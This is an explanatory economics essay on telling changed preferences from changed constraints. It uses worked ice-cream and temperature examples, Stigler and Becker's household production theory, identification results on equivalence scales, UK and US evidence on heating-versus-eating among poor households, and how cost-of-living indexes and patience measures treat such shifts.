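# Changed preferences or changed constraints: explaining behaviour that shifts with temperature, mood and other circumstances

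## How one set of preferences can lead to different choices

People choose differently when their circumstances change. Someone who buys one ice cream on a cool day may buy three on a hot day, and the same person may eat worse when money runs short or turn down invitations when their mood is low. Economists can explain such a shift in two ways. Either the person's preferences changed, or their preferences stayed the same while prices, their income or their surroundings changed. Which explanation is right matters for predicting what the person will do next and for judging whether the new circumstances left them better or worse off. Purchase records very often fit both explanations.

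A *preference function* ranks everything a person consumes or undergoes. It is written as a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to whatever the person ranks higher. The ranking includes the afternoon heat as well as the ice cream. Heat is *forced consumption*, something a person undergoes in an amount that circumstances set. The *budget constraint* is the limit that prices, money, time and abilities set on what a person can have.

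Suppose the ice cream buyer has 20 to spend and ice cream costs 2 a unit. Let x be the units of ice cream, y the money left for everything else, and T the temperature in degrees Celsius. The preference function is

U = y + (T/5)·ln x

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as x grows, so that each extra unit of ice cream adds less than the one before. The value of one more unit is the *marginal utility* of ice cream, here T/(5x). The marginal utility of other spending is always 1. The person therefore goes on buying until one more unit is worth exactly its price: T/(5x) = 2, which gives x = T/10. At 10°C they buy 1 unit and have 18 left over. At 30°C they buy 3 and have 14 left over. The function, the price and the income are the same on both days.

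The result comes from *complementarity*, which means that more of one thing raises the value of an extra unit of another. Here, the cross-derivative of U with respect to x and T is 1/(5x), which is positive. Someone who already has one unit of ice cream would give up other spending for a little more at a rate of 2 per unit at 10°C and 6 per unit at 30°C. This rate is a safer measure of complementarity than the cross-derivative because it does not depend on the scale of U. Multiplying the whole function by some number on hot days would change the cross-derivative without changing any purchases.

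### Three descriptions of the same shift

An economist can write down the extra two ice creams in at least three ways.

Temperature can be a good in the bundle whose amount the person doesn't choose. As described above, the person has a fixed ranking of combinations of ice cream, other spending and temperature, and may choose differently when the weather changes the temperature.

Heat can instead alter the cost of producing comfort. On this description the person wants comfort, C, rather than ice cream itself, and makes it from ice cream according to C = (T/5)·ln x, with U = y + C. Nobody sells comfort, but it has a *shadow price*, which is what it costs a person to get one more unit of something. Here that is 10x/T. For a person who has bought one ice cream, it is 1 on the cool day and one third on the hot day. Comfort was cheaper on the hot day, so they made more of it, until the next unit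 again cost 1.

Another explanation is that the taste for ice cream changed. Utility is then U = y + a·ln x, with no temperature term, where a was 2 on the cool day and 6 on the hot day.

At either temperature, all three formulas reduce to the same expression, y + 2·ln x at 10°C and y + 6·ln x at 30°C. They therefore predict the same purchases, both those observed and those the person would have made at any other price or income in the same weather. They differ only in whether temperature enters through the ranking, the recipe or an unexplained coefficient. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Receipts from 10°C and 30°C days could not distinguish these three, however many were collected.

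Two receipts are even weaker evidence. The person had the same money and faced the same price on both days, so they could afford either basket each time. Perhaps they were indifferent between one ice cream with 18 left over and three with 14 left over, and picked one basket on Tuesday and the other on Friday for reasons unrelated to temperature.

Varying the budget removes that possibility. The standard test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a person picks basket A when they could have afforded basket B, A is at least as good as B for them; if B would also have left money over, A is strictly better. GARP rules out any chain of these comparisons that leads back to its starting basket and includes a strict one. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases fit some utility function if and only if they pass this test (Quah and Tserenjigmid, 2022, *Price Heterogeneity as a source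 of Heterogenous Demand*).

Now suppose that on the hot day the price is 4 and the person's income is 22.50. They buy 1.5 units and keep 16.50. That basket would have cost 19.50 on the cool day, when they had 20 and chose one ice cream with 18 left over, so the cool-day basket is strictly better. But on the hot day the cool-day basket would have cost 22, less than their income, and they chose the other basket, so the hot-day basket is strictly better. No ranking of ice cream and money alone can explain both choices. Something about the day has to enter the explanation, but the test cannot show whether it enters as a forced good, a recipe or a taste.

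An economist who never recorded the temperature would have a harder problem. Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, considered a researcher who observes choices of all but one of the goods a consumer chooses among. Revealed preference then puts essentially no restrictions on the observed choices, even if the researcher also sees either the quantity or the price of the missing good. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a counterexample to one of the original proofs and supplied a new proof of the proposition. If comfort is the missing good, almost any pattern of ice cream purchases is consistent with one unchanging preference function over ice cream, money and comfort.

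### Prices before tastes

When several descriptions fit equally well, an economist could adopt a rule about which one to try first. The best-known rule comes from George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste. Stigler and Becker instead say that people don't argue over tastes, just as they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

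Stigler and Becker objected that the usual view ends inquiry too early, because an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has nothing further to contribute and hands the problem to psychologists. On their own view, "the economist continues to search for differences in prices or incomes". They called the thesis that tastes are stable an assertion about the world that no one could prove directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it led to more useful results than its rival.

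What makes the search feasible is a theory of household production. In the older theory a household gets utility from the goods it buys. In Stigler and Becker's version the household gets utility from "commodities" that it makes for itself:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

Shops sell goods but not commodities (a warm house, the enjoyment of a concert, relief on a hot afternoon), so commodities have only shadow prices, which depend on wages, skills and everything else that goes into producing them. The theory also defines income more broadly, as "full income", the most money a household could make if it used all its time and other resources to earn it. An hour spent queueing therefore counts as forgone income even when nobody pays for it. Economists using the theory can look at many more prices and incomes than those recorded in market transactions.

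Older people are often reluctant to change their ways when a country develops. Stigler and Becker supposed that young and old have the same preferences but have built up different stocks of skill and knowledge, whereas the common explanation is that the young are more easily drawn to novelty. An older person's skills suit the old environment, replacing them is expensive, and few years remain to benefit from new ones, so the new way of life has a higher shadow price for the old.

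Their treatment of advertising is closest to the ice cream example. Critics such as John Kenneth Galbraith held that advertisements create wants. Stigler and Becker proposed that a household combines a product with what it knows, or believes, about the product to produce a commodity. In the simplest case the commodity is Z = g·x, where x is the quantity of the product and g rises with advertising. The commodity's shadow price is the product's price divided by g. A successful campaign raises g, which makes the commodity cheaper, and the household moves along an unchanged demand curve for the commodity.

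Heat can play the same role as advertising. Suppose each ice cream gives T/10 units of relief, which is 1 unit on the cool day and 3 on the hot day. The shadow price of relief then falls from 2 to two thirds. If the person's preference function is U = y + 4·√Z, they buy 1 unit of relief at the higher price and 9 at the lower, and 9 units of relief take 3 ice creams. These purchases are the same as before, although the formula is different. The result depends on how strongly the demand for relief responds to its price. With U = y + 2·ln Z, the person would buy exactly one ice cream in either weather, because on the hot day they want three times as much relief and each ice cream gives three times as much. So "ice cream works better when it's hot" is not enough to explain why people buy more of it.

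Stigler and Becker said that their approach was more than relabelling, and pointed to new predictions. In their model, for instance, a firm gains more from extra advertising when demand for the commodity responds more strongly to price. Robert Pollak, an economist of the family, was by his own account one of Becker's most persistent critics. In *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (2002), he wrote that for explaining behaviour it is "mere semantics" whether economists attribute an unexplained difference to household technology or to taste. But he thought the choice matters for judging welfare, since it can reverse the conclusion about whether a policy made people better off.

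Pollak's remark concerns only *unobserved* differences, so the production description can still be tested when the difference is measured. Suppose someone measures, without looking at purchases, how much relief an ice cream gives at each temperature, and finds that it triples between 10°C and 30°C. If the production description is right, a person who pays 2 units of money per ice cream at 30°C should end up with the same relief, 9 units, as a person who pays two thirds of a unit at 10°C. Without the measurement, the economist picks whatever recipe fits the purchases, and has learned no more than the economist who wrote that *a* rose from 2 to 6.

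Economists can classify the same change as one in tastes or one in skill. *At What Price?* (2002), a report by an American expert panel of the National Research Council on how to measure consumer prices, considers a golfer who gets more out of the same club by becoming better at using it. The panel classed that as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker would have called it an increase in skill, which belongs in the recipe for turning purchases into what people want. The panel concluded that the golfer would behave just as if the manufacturer had improved the club, and that in general nobody can tell a change in tastes from a change in quality by watching what consumers do.

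Quah and Tserenjigmid have since made the equivalence exact. They imagined a researcher who knows how much each consumer spends on each good, but only the average price of each good. The researcher can explain differences in spending by giving each consumer their own preferences, or by giving them all the same utility function and letting each face, or perceive, different prices. If the personal prices only have to average out to the known prices, the common-utility model can fit any data, which is one reason for the charge that nobody can test the Stigler–Becker thesis. If each consumer's price for a good must be a fixed multiple of the average (someone whose price is 10% above average once is 10% above it every time), the two models fit exactly the same sets of data.

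The theorem compares different people, but its mathematics also applies to one person in different weather. The ice cream buyer could have the cool-day function y + 2·ln x every day, but on hot days treat ice cream as if it cost a third of the marked price. At a marked price p, they would then buy 6/p units on hot days (3 units at a price of 2), exactly as someone with the coefficient 6 would. Misjudging the price is a poor explanation of why people buy more ice cream on hot days, but purchase records cannot rule it out.

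### What purchases leave out

Stigler and Becker's advice is about where to look for an explanation. Other researchers have studied what economists can infer about preferences from purchases made while circumstances stay the same, and the results are partly encouraging.

The central tool is *conditional demand*, which comes from Pollak (1969), *Conditional demand functions and consumption theory*. Pollak studied a consumer who cannot choose the amount of one good, for example because of a ration or a commitment that is fixed in the short run, and who spends the remaining money on everything else. Conditional demand is what this consumer buys, given prices, the money left to spend and the amount of the fixed good. Pollak showed that as long as that amount stays the same, conditional demand meets every requirement that ordinary demand meets, so the usual tests and inferences apply.

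Temperature is a ration of this kind, with a price of zero. At a steady 30°C, the ice cream buyer behaves like a textbook consumer with the preference function y + 6·ln x. That function expresses their *conditional preferences*, which rank the things they can choose when the circumstances are held fixed. This also makes Varian's theorem less discouraging, because a missing good can explain almost any pattern of purchases only if its quantity varies unobserved.

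Economists call preferences *separable* when conditional preferences do not vary with the condition. The preferences U = y + 2·ln x − T/4 are separable, so the person buys one ice cream in any weather. They also dislike the heat, but their purchases do not show it. So behaviour that stays the same across conditions is not evidence that the condition leaves a person unaffected. The National Research Council panel doubted that separability holds for weather in practice, since it would require a family's choice between food and fuel not to depend on the temperature outside.

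The limit on all this is easy to prove. Take the original function and add any term g(T) that depends on temperature alone:

U = y + (T/5)·ln x + g(T)

The person gets the same g(T) whatever they buy, because their purchases don't affect the temperature. The term therefore cancels when they compare two baskets on the same day, and they buy the same things as they would without it, at every price and income. However, g(T) does change how they compare one day with another. The table shows a person with 20 to spend, first with no added term and then with g(T) = −T/4.

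| Temperature | Ice cream | Left for other things | U with no added term | U with −T/4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 1 | 18 | 18 | 15.5 |
| 30°C | 3 | 14 | 20.59 | 13.09 |

This person is better off on the hot day by 2.59 in units of money without the added term, and worse off by 2.41 with it, but they buy the same things either way. We can therefore infer conditional preferences from purchases, but not whether the person likes heat. Any other transformation that preserves the ranking within each temperature would also leave purchases unchanged, including one that makes money worth twice as much on hot days, provided the person cannot move money from one day to another.

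Economists associate this result with Pollak and Terence Wales, who raised it in 1979 about families rather than weather. Governments that set poverty lines want to know how much more money a couple or a family with children needs to be as well off as a single adult, a ratio called an *equivalence scale*. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006) state in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power* that no record of what households buy at different prices and incomes can ever identify such a scale. Children take the place of temperature in the argument. Parents' spending shows how they rank food against clothes, given that they have two children. It doesn't show how much they enjoy having two children, because that is a g, which cancels out when they compare one purchase with another. Machine-learning researchers run into an equivalent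 result when they try to infer a reward function, their counterpart of a preference function, from behaviour.

Browning and colleagues note that purchases can still identify *changes* in equivalence scales as prices move, though not their levels, as Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel proved in 1991. The ice cream example shows why. If the price doubles from 2 to 4, a person at 10°C needs 1.39 more money to be as well off as before, and a person at 30°C needs 4.16 more. Both figures are the same for every g(T), because the temperature stays fixed when the price changes, so the term drops out. An economist can therefore establish how much more the price rise hurts a person in hot weather, but not how well off the person was on the hot day compared with the cool one before the price rose.

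Some researchers fill the gap by assumption. Ruiz-Castillo (1994), in *The Evolution of the Standard of Living in Spain, 1973-74 to 1980-81*, used two surveys of about 24,000 households each to compare large families with small ones. He assumed that all households share one utility function over both goods and household characteristics. He did not know that function, so he chose a range of weights for household size himself, rather than deriving them from the surveys, and checked how far his conclusions depended on them.

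Browning and colleagues gave up on comparing a household with a single person and instead asked how much money a woman living alone would need to buy goods that she ranks equal to what she consumes as a wife. This question involves only one person's ranking of goods, and in their model it can be answered with data on purchases. The answer can be used in life insurance, as the sum that would restore a widow's material standard of living. That sum includes nothing for grief or for any change in what she wants that her husband's death might cause, so it omits the term g from the ice cream example.

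The National Research Council panel made a similar choice for the consumer price index, the official American measure of inflation. It preferred an index that holds temperature and other background conditions constant, because it thought a price index should change only when prices do. An unusually hot summer would therefore not raise the index if prices stayed the same, even though a family would have to spend more to stay comfortable and most people would accept that the cost of living had gone up. The panel admitted that this approach works less well for comparing places. Comparing Phoenix with San Francisco as if they had the same climate serves no obvious purpose.

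### Data that would narrow the choice

In discussing the Pollak–Wales result, the economist Kapteyn remarked that the most obvious remedy for an identification problem is more information. More receipts of the same kind would not help, but three other kinds of evidence would each help with a different part of the problem.

Varying prices while the condition stays fixed shows the shape of conditional preferences. Two of the formulas above, y + (T/5)·ln x and y + 4·√(T·x/10), give identical purchases at a price of 2: one ice cream at 10°C and three at 30°C. If the price rises to 4 while the weather stays hot, the logarithmic buyer takes 1.5 units and spends 6, as before, while the square-root buyer takes 0.75 units and spends 3. A few price changes on hot days and a few on cool ones would therefore rule out many candidate functions, and would also reveal whether a person's hot-day choices fit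 no stable ranking. They would not distinguish a forced good from a recipe or a taste coefficient that gives the same demand at every price, and they would reveal nothing about g(T).

How people behave when an earlier condition returns helps show whether a change lasted. If the temperature drops back to 10°C and the person goes back to buying one ice cream, that counts against a lasting change of taste, though their taste may still vary with the temperature. If they now buy two, something persisted, perhaps a habit they picked up in the hot week or a rise in income that nobody recorded.

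At that point the two camps disagree about little. An economist who gives each day its own coefficient can fit any past record of purchases but can't predict tomorrow's. To forecast purchases on a 20°C day, they need a rule for how the coefficient depends on temperature. The rule a = T/5 correctly predicts two ice creams, and it is also the forced-consumption description in different notation. The camps still disagree about whether a person has a single ranking, the same on hot and cool days, that covers both kinds of day, but ordinary purchases never require such a ranking.

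The added term does affect whether a person would pay to change the condition. Suppose a hall beside the ice cream stand is always at 10°C, and the afternoon outside is at 30°C. The person in the right-hand column of the table would pay up to 2.41 to spend the afternoon in the hall. The person with no added term would have to be paid at least 2.59 to do so. Offering entry for a fee of 1 would therefore distinguish the two people, even though their ice cream purchases always match.

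People get offers of this sort in markets all the time, though rarely such clean ones. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) describes how economists use differences in house prices between cities to put a value on climate. A 2013 paper that it cites estimated that households would pay $5.90 a month for each degree by which a city is warmer in January, and $5.46 a month for each degree by which it is cooler in July. Such figures provide information about g(T) that no amount of grocery data could. But they depend on the researcher having accounted for everything else that differs between warm and cold cities, from wages to beaches. Another problem is that people who can't stand heat have mostly avoided the hot cities already.

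Another test is to vary when the person makes the offer. Someone with a single unchanging preference function who knows that the afternoon will reach 30°C should offer the same 2.41 for a place in the hall at eight in the morning, when it is still cool, as at noon in the heat. If the morning offer is lower, either the person ranks hot afternoons differently in the morning than in the afternoon, or the ranking is the same and the person misjudged in the morning how the heat would feel. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of what the person expected.

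## Cold winters, heating and food

When a British winter is unusually cold, some poor households eat less. News outlets have described them as choosing between "heating and eating". Cold winters are in one way easier to analyse than hot afternoons, because households can keep warm by burning fuel, and their bills show roughly what that costs. Economists can therefore work out how the weather changes what these households can afford.

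### How a cold month acts like a loss of income

*Is There a Heat or Eat Trade-Off in the UK?* (Beatty, Blow and Crossley, 2011) begins by modelling a household with the preference function U(f, h, x), where f is food, h is the temperature inside the home and x is other goods. The outside temperature, τ, is not part of this function. It instead affects how much fuel the household needs to keep its home at h, which is given by a separate function, Z(h, τ). The fuel needed rises with h and falls with τ. This is household production again, with the household using fuel to produce warmth.

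Let p be the price of food, q the price of fuel, and k the extra fuel needed to make the home one degree warmer. One more degree then costs q·k, which is the shadow price of warmth. The household does best when

marginal utility of food = λ·p

marginal utility of warmth = λ·q·k

where λ is the marginal utility of money.

A household with savings or credit can move money between months, and does so until it expects a pound to be worth as much to it next month as it is this month. The cost of one cold month is small compared with the household's spending over the years, so λ barely changes. Since the price of food hasn't changed either, the household buys about as much food as before and pays for the extra heating out of savings.

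The household may still respond to a change in relative prices. Beatty and colleagues assume that k rises as the weather gets colder, which makes warmth more expensive compared with food. The household might then heat the home a little less and eat a little more, since hot food such as soup also warms people. Food spending would then rise in cold weather.

A household with no savings and no credit has to pay for this month's fuel and food out of this month's income. If the price of warmth rises by 1%, its food purchases change by

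s − w·e per cent

Here s is the substitution effect, the change in food purchases if the household received enough extra income to be no worse off. Buying the soup is part of this effect. The share of the budget spent on fuel is w, and e is the income elasticity of food, the percentage by which food purchases change when income changes by 1%. The product w·e is the income effect, which arises because more expensive warmth leaves the household poorer. It is larger for households that spend much of their budget on fuel, and these are mostly poor.

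Beatty and colleagues also consider a household that must keep its home at a fixed temperature whatever the cost. The fuel bill comes off its income before it buys anything else, so a cold month is exactly equivalent to a cut in income.

A simple model of a house gives the same result even when the household is free to turn the heating down. Suppose the house loses heat in proportion to the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and each degree of gap costs £4 a month in fuel. A household with £500 a month keeps the house at 18°C. In an ordinary winter month, when it averages 5°C outside, the gap is 13 degrees and the bill is £52. In a month that averages 3°C, the bill is £60. One more degree indoors costs £4 in either month. The colder month therefore leaves the household £8 poorer without changing any price, including the shadow price of warmth.

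The household's preferences are the same in each of these cases. With savings, it can pay the £8 and make it up by spending 67p less a month for a year. Without savings, it has to find the £8 now. Suppose it normally spends £125 of its £500 on food. If it cuts everything except fuel in the same proportion, its food spending falls by 1.8%. If it can't put off the rent or its other payments and keeps the house at 18°C, the whole £8 comes out of its food spending, which falls by 6.4%.

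### What households spent in cold months

To see whether households behave like this, Beatty and colleagues used a British survey in which about 7,000 households a year keep a two-week spending diary. They studied the 80,966 households surveyed from 1974 to 2007 that had at least one member aged 60 or over. Older people are most at risk from cold and have fewer years over which to spread a cost.

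Households may spend more on food every winter simply because some items, such as fresh fruit, cost more then. To exclude such seasonal patterns, Beatty and colleagues predicted each month's temperature from the region, the time of year and a slow trend, and defined a shock as the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures. They grouped the shocks by standard deviation, a measure of how far temperatures usually stray from the prediction. About one winter month in forty is more than two standard deviations colder than predicted, which is at least about 2.2°C colder. They measured shocks over one month for food and three months for fuel because the survey records the two kinds of spending over different periods.

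They then compared spending in ordinary and unusual periods, allowing for region, month, long-run trend, household size, number of rooms and whether the household owned or rented its home. The table gives the estimated change in spending for households interviewed between November and February. An asterisk marks estimates that Beatty and colleagues report as statistically significant at the 5% level or better.

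| Winter months | Fuel, 1–2 standard deviations colder | Fuel, more than 2 colder | Food, 1–2 colder | Food, more than 2 colder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All older households | +6.6%* | −2.2% | +0.5% | −2.2%* |
| Poorest quarter by total spending | +6.8%* | −6.2% | −2.0% | −6.8%* |

In moderately cold periods, both groups spent about 7% more on fuel, and Beatty and colleagues found no significant cut in food spending by either. In the coldest months, the poorest quarter cut food spending by 6.8%. The journal version, *Is There a 'Heat-or-Eat' Trade-Off in the UK?* (Beatty, Blow and Crossley, 2014), reaches the same main conclusion, that the poorest older households cannot spread the cost of the coldest months.

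The size of the food cut is only just plausible. Between 2004 and 2007, the poorest quarter of households spent on average 25% of their budget on food and 11% on fuel, compared with 9% and 3.3% for the richest quarter. Cutting food by 6.8% therefore frees about 1.7% of a poor household's budget. In the £500 example, a month 2.2°C colder than usual costs an extra £8.80, or just under 1.8% of the budget. So the estimate is about right if poor households offset nearly all of that cost by cutting food, and almost none of it by turning the heating down or putting off other purchases. Yet Beatty and colleagues note that households can protect their food spending by waiting longer to replace durable goods. Households spent a larger share of their budgets on fuel in some earlier years of the survey, which would make the cut easier to explain.

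The fuel figures are harder to reconcile with the model. If poor households cut food to pay for heating, their fuel spending should rise most in the coldest spells, but it doesn't rise significantly then. The estimate for the poorest quarter is a fall of 6.2%, though it is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 5%). Because of the different measuring periods, the food and fuel estimates also don't cover quite the same spells of weather. Even so, the study never shows the same households spending more on fuel and less on food in the worst cold.

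The way people pay for fuel may be part of the reason. In the poorest quarter, 28% of households paid through a slot or card meter as they used fuel, 36% paid afterwards and 34% paid in equal instalments through the year. For households without these meters, extra fuel burned in a cold month may not show up in that month's spending. But a household whose bill hasn't arrived hasn't yet paid for the extra fuel, so if it eats less during the cold month, it must be setting money aside for the bill.

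The fall in food spending matches the rise in fuel spending more closely in moderately cold periods. In those periods the poorest quarter spent 6.8% more on fuel, about 0.75% of their budget, and 2% less on food, 0.5% of their budget. Beatty and colleagues don't count the food cut as significant, though it is more than twice its printed standard error.

Unusually warm winters test the same idea in reverse, since a household that saves on heating should have more to spend on food. In the warmest winter periods, the poorest quarter of households spent 13% less on fuel. Their food spending in the warmest months rose by an estimated 0.7%, but with a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they spent more on food.

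*Heat or Eat?*, an earlier American study by Bhattacharya, DeLeire and colleagues (2003), used data on food and home fuel spending from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, and data on calories, diet quality, vitamin deficiencies and anaemia from a separate national health survey. Both poor and richer families spent more on fuel in unusually cold weather. According to the summary by Beatty and colleagues, only poor families also cut their food spending.

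The health survey matters because spending data alone can't show whether people ate less or only bought less. *Heat or eat?* (Yang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a 10% drop in calorie intake in winter among adults and children in poor families, with no drop among the rich. But a drop in winter is weaker evidence than a drop in unusually cold weather, because winter differs from summer in many ways besides the heating bill.

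Extreme heat can strain budgets in a similar way where people pay to cool their homes. Kim (2017), in *Heat or Eat?*, studied American households that receive SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor people buy food. Extremely hot or cold weather reduced their spending on food at home and worsened their food security (the ability to count on getting enough to eat).

Yang and colleagues' own study is more recent but less informative about the model. They compared the diets of 3,919 people in England aged 50 to 90, using interviews from 2018 and 2019. They counted a household as fuel-poor if its fuel needs cost more than the national median and paying for them would leave it below the poverty line. People in such households ate 0.41 fewer portions of fruit and vegetables a day than others, and had somewhat lower odds of a better overall diet score. Yang and colleagues found no consistent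 link with diet when they instead counted households that spent more than a tenth of their income on fuel, or people who said their home was too cold in winter. The measure that showed a link includes low income, and they did not adjust for income, so the difference could reflect poverty regardless of heating costs.

### Appetite, shopping trips and illness

*Effects of Acute Heat and Cold Exposures at Rest or during Exercise* (Millet, Siracusa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 13 laboratory trials with 199 adults who could eat as much as they liked during or after a spell of heat, cold or comfortable temperatures. Compared with comfortable temperatures, they ate about 750 kilojoules (roughly 180 calories) more in the cold and about 635 kilojoules less in the heat. This is evidence against the idea that cold weather changes people's tastes by putting them off food.

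These trials are a poor guide to how pensioners respond to a cold month. The participants were all 52 or younger, most were fit young men, and many exercised during the experiment. Millet and colleagues also found signs that trials showing no effect of cold had gone unpublished. But a change in appetite could explain the British and American results only if cold made people less hungry, and the trials give no reason to think it does. If cold makes poor people hungrier too, the fall in their food spending understates how much they are going without.

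Comparing rich and poor households helps because everyone in a region has the same weather. If cold changed people's taste for food, richer households should also change what they buy. Beatty and colleagues did not estimate the response of richer households separately, since their "all households" group includes the poorest quarter. The poorest group made up about 30% of the winter sample and cut food by 6.8%, while the whole sample cut it by 2.2%, which implies that the remaining households cut it by only 0.3% on average, roughly.

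This comparison assumes that cold would affect rich and poor people's food purchases in the same way if money were no obstacle, though their preferences may otherwise differ. The assumption is reasonable for appetite but doubtful for shopping. An older person who walks to the shops may stay at home when the pavements are icy, while someone with a car drives as usual. If poorer people are less likely to own cars, cold weather would reduce their food purchases more, even if they had plenty of money for food.

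Zhang, Ahmadiani and colleagues (2025) analysed American grocery purchases from 2004 to 2020 and found that households spent more on food at home in cold conditions and less in hot ones. They think this is probably because people change how they store food, how often they shop and how they prepare meals. Poor households that cut back on food in the cold are therefore departing from the usual pattern among American households.

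Beatty and colleagues considered whether households were eating what they already had in the cupboard. They found that spending fell in every major food category, including dairy products, fruit and vegetables, which don't keep for long. This counts against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out missed shopping trips, since a person who stays at home buys neither fresh nor tinned food. Illness might also explain the fall, since poor people may live in colder homes, cold can make older people ill, and someone who is ill may not want to eat.

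Other evidence could distinguish a shortage of money from these alternatives. If people only postponed a trip to the shops, their food spending should rise above normal once the weather improves. If they were short of money, households with prepayment meters should cut food spending more than similar households that pay in instalments. Beatty and colleagues suggested studying this, but warned that households are not randomly assigned to payment methods.

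Researchers could also study how households respond to a loss of money unrelated to cold. Beatty and colleagues cite an American study by Gicheva, Hastings and Villas-Boas (2010), which found some evidence that food spending changes when petrol prices do. Expensive petrol doesn't affect appetite, but it might also discourage people from driving to the supermarket. A change in rent or in a benefit payment would avoid that problem. If poor households cut food spending by as much for each pound lost that way as for each extra pound spent on heating, appetite, ice and illness would explain little of the cut in cold weather.

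For now, the constraint explanation is the best supported. It predicts that poor households will cut back on food and richer ones will not, and data from two countries show this. The British estimates for the coldest months are too weak to show how much of the money saved on food went to heating.

### Whether a cold winter raises the cost of living

Statisticians who measure inflation face a version of the same question. A cost-of-living index compares the least money a household needs to reach a given standard of living in two periods. In the £500 example, the household needs £508 in the cold month to have the same warmth, food and other goods as in an ordinary month. On this definition, its cost of living has risen by 1.6%, although prices have not changed.

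The National Research Council panel preferred an index that holds the weather fixed, the kind economists call a *conditional* cost-of-living index. It compares, at different prices, the least a household must spend on market goods to reach a given standard of living while the weather, public services and everything else outside the market stay at a chosen level. For the household in the example, the index does not change in the cold month.

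The panel's main argument used the example of a local government that raises sales taxes to build a bridge. People on average gain as much from the bridge as they lose in tax, so an index that counts everything affecting their welfare would not change. The panel thought a price index should rise, because goods in the shops cost more and the bridge, however useful, does not affect the level of prices. The cold winter is the reverse case, in which people are worse off but prices have not changed. Some economists reject almost any exclusion of this kind. They would set the value of the bridge against the tax, or leave the tax increase out of the index.

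Beatty and colleagues describe cold weather as raising the price of warmth, by which they mean its shadow price. The panel means the prices that shops and fuel suppliers charge, and these have not changed. But the panel did not always use shop prices. It thought that if a razor blade that used to give five shaves now gives ten, a statistician should compare the cost per shave. By the same reasoning, one could compare the cost of a warm room. However, the razor blade is a better product, whereas the gas is the same and only the weather has changed. The panel admitted that the line between better products and changed circumstances is hard to draw for technology. It thought better treatment for heart attacks should count as an improvement in what people buy, but a general rise in life expectancy should not.

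A conditional cost-of-living index also depends on which weather it holds fixed. Suppose fuel becomes 25% more expensive and the household in the example stays as warm as before and keeps its other purchases the same. In an ordinary month its fuel bill rises from £52 to £65, adding 2.6% to its cost of living. In the cold month the bill rises from £60 to £75, adding 3.0%. Both figures are correct conditional indexes for the same household and the same price rise. The panel doubted that any practical index could account for such differences.

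The panel treated changes in taste much as it treated changes in the weather. A person who becomes a vegetarian may spend less on food and feel just as well fed. Counting this as a fall in the cost of living would mean valuing one set of tastes against another, which most economists prefer to avoid. The conditional index uses the original tastes instead, so it becomes less relevant to people the more their tastes change. Since the panel saw no reliable way to detect a change in taste, it accepted that statisticians have to assume there was none. A conditional index holds both the weather and tastes fixed, so statisticians don't need to decide whether a cold month changed people's preferences or their constraints.

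A government that wants to protect poor people from the cold can't ignore the weather in this way, because benefits tied to a conditional index would give the household in the example nothing towards its £8. At the time of Beatty and colleagues' working paper, the British government dealt with cold separately. It paid certain low-income households £25 for each run of seven days with average temperatures below freezing, and gave most households with someone aged 60 or over a fixed sum each winter whatever the weather. A month that averaged 3°C instead of 5°C could pass without triggering the £25 payment. Beatty and colleagues concluded that the existing programmes may not have protected the poorest households enough.

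Heating bills can help a government set such a payment, because they show what it costs to keep a home at 18°C in colder weather. They don't show how much people mind the cold outdoors, which is the term g(T) from the ice cream example.

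## Patience and risk-taking on hot days and before payday

Economists usually treat patience and willingness to take risks as fixed features of a person's preferences. Patience is how much weight a person gives to later satisfaction compared with satisfaction now. If a hot night or an empty bank account changed these preferences, it would also affect decisions about saving, schooling and starting a business. Some studies record more impatience when people are hot or short of money. But people's answers in such studies also depend on how much they need money that week, so a researcher can mistake a change in someone's budget for a change in their patience.

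### How choices between dates measure patience

Researchers usually measure patience with a list of choices between money now and money later. In Dean and Sautmann's (2020) *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, each choice was between 300 West African francs in a week and a smaller or larger sum today, which rose from 50 to 400 francs down the list. Someone who turns down 200 francs today but accepts 250 needs between 20% and 50% more to wait a week.

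The standard interpretation puts all of that extra down to impatience. It assumes *narrow bracketing*, which means that people consider the payments in isolation from the rest of their finances. Suppose they don't. A person spends c₀ this week and c₁ next week, and their utility is

ln c₀ + δ·ln c₁

where δ, the discount factor, is the weight they give to next week. A person with no impatience has a δ of 1. The marginal utility of spending is 1/c₀ this week and δ/c₁ next week. For a small payment to be worth waiting for, it therefore has to grow by a factor of at least

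c₁/(δ·c₀)

Suppose a person with no impatience will spend 90 this week and 100 next week. They need 100/90 times as much money, or about 11% more, to wait a week. A researcher who ignores their spending would record a weekly discount factor of 0.9. Compounded, that would mean the person wanted about 240 times as much money to wait a year.

| Spending this week | Spending next week | True discount factor | Extra needed to wait a week |
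|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0% |
| 90 | 100 | 1 | 11% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 110 | 100 | 1 | −9% |
| 133 | 67 | 0.5 | 0% |

A patient person who is short of cash gives the same answers as an impatient person who isn't. The bottom row, adapted from an example by Dean and Sautmann, shows the opposite error: an impatient person whose answers on the price list show no impatience. This person cares half as much about next week as about this week, and can save and borrow without interest. Because they are already spending twice as much this week as they will next week, another franc is worth the same to them in either week.

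A shortage of cash has this effect only if the person can't easily borrow. With an interest-free loan, the person who was going to spend 90 and 100 would borrow 5, spend 95 in each week and need no extra payment to wait. More generally, someone who can borrow and save freely at the market interest rate should ask for that rate in the experiment, however patient they are. So if people consider their wider finances, a price list measures the shadow price of money this week in terms of money next week, which depends only partly on patience.

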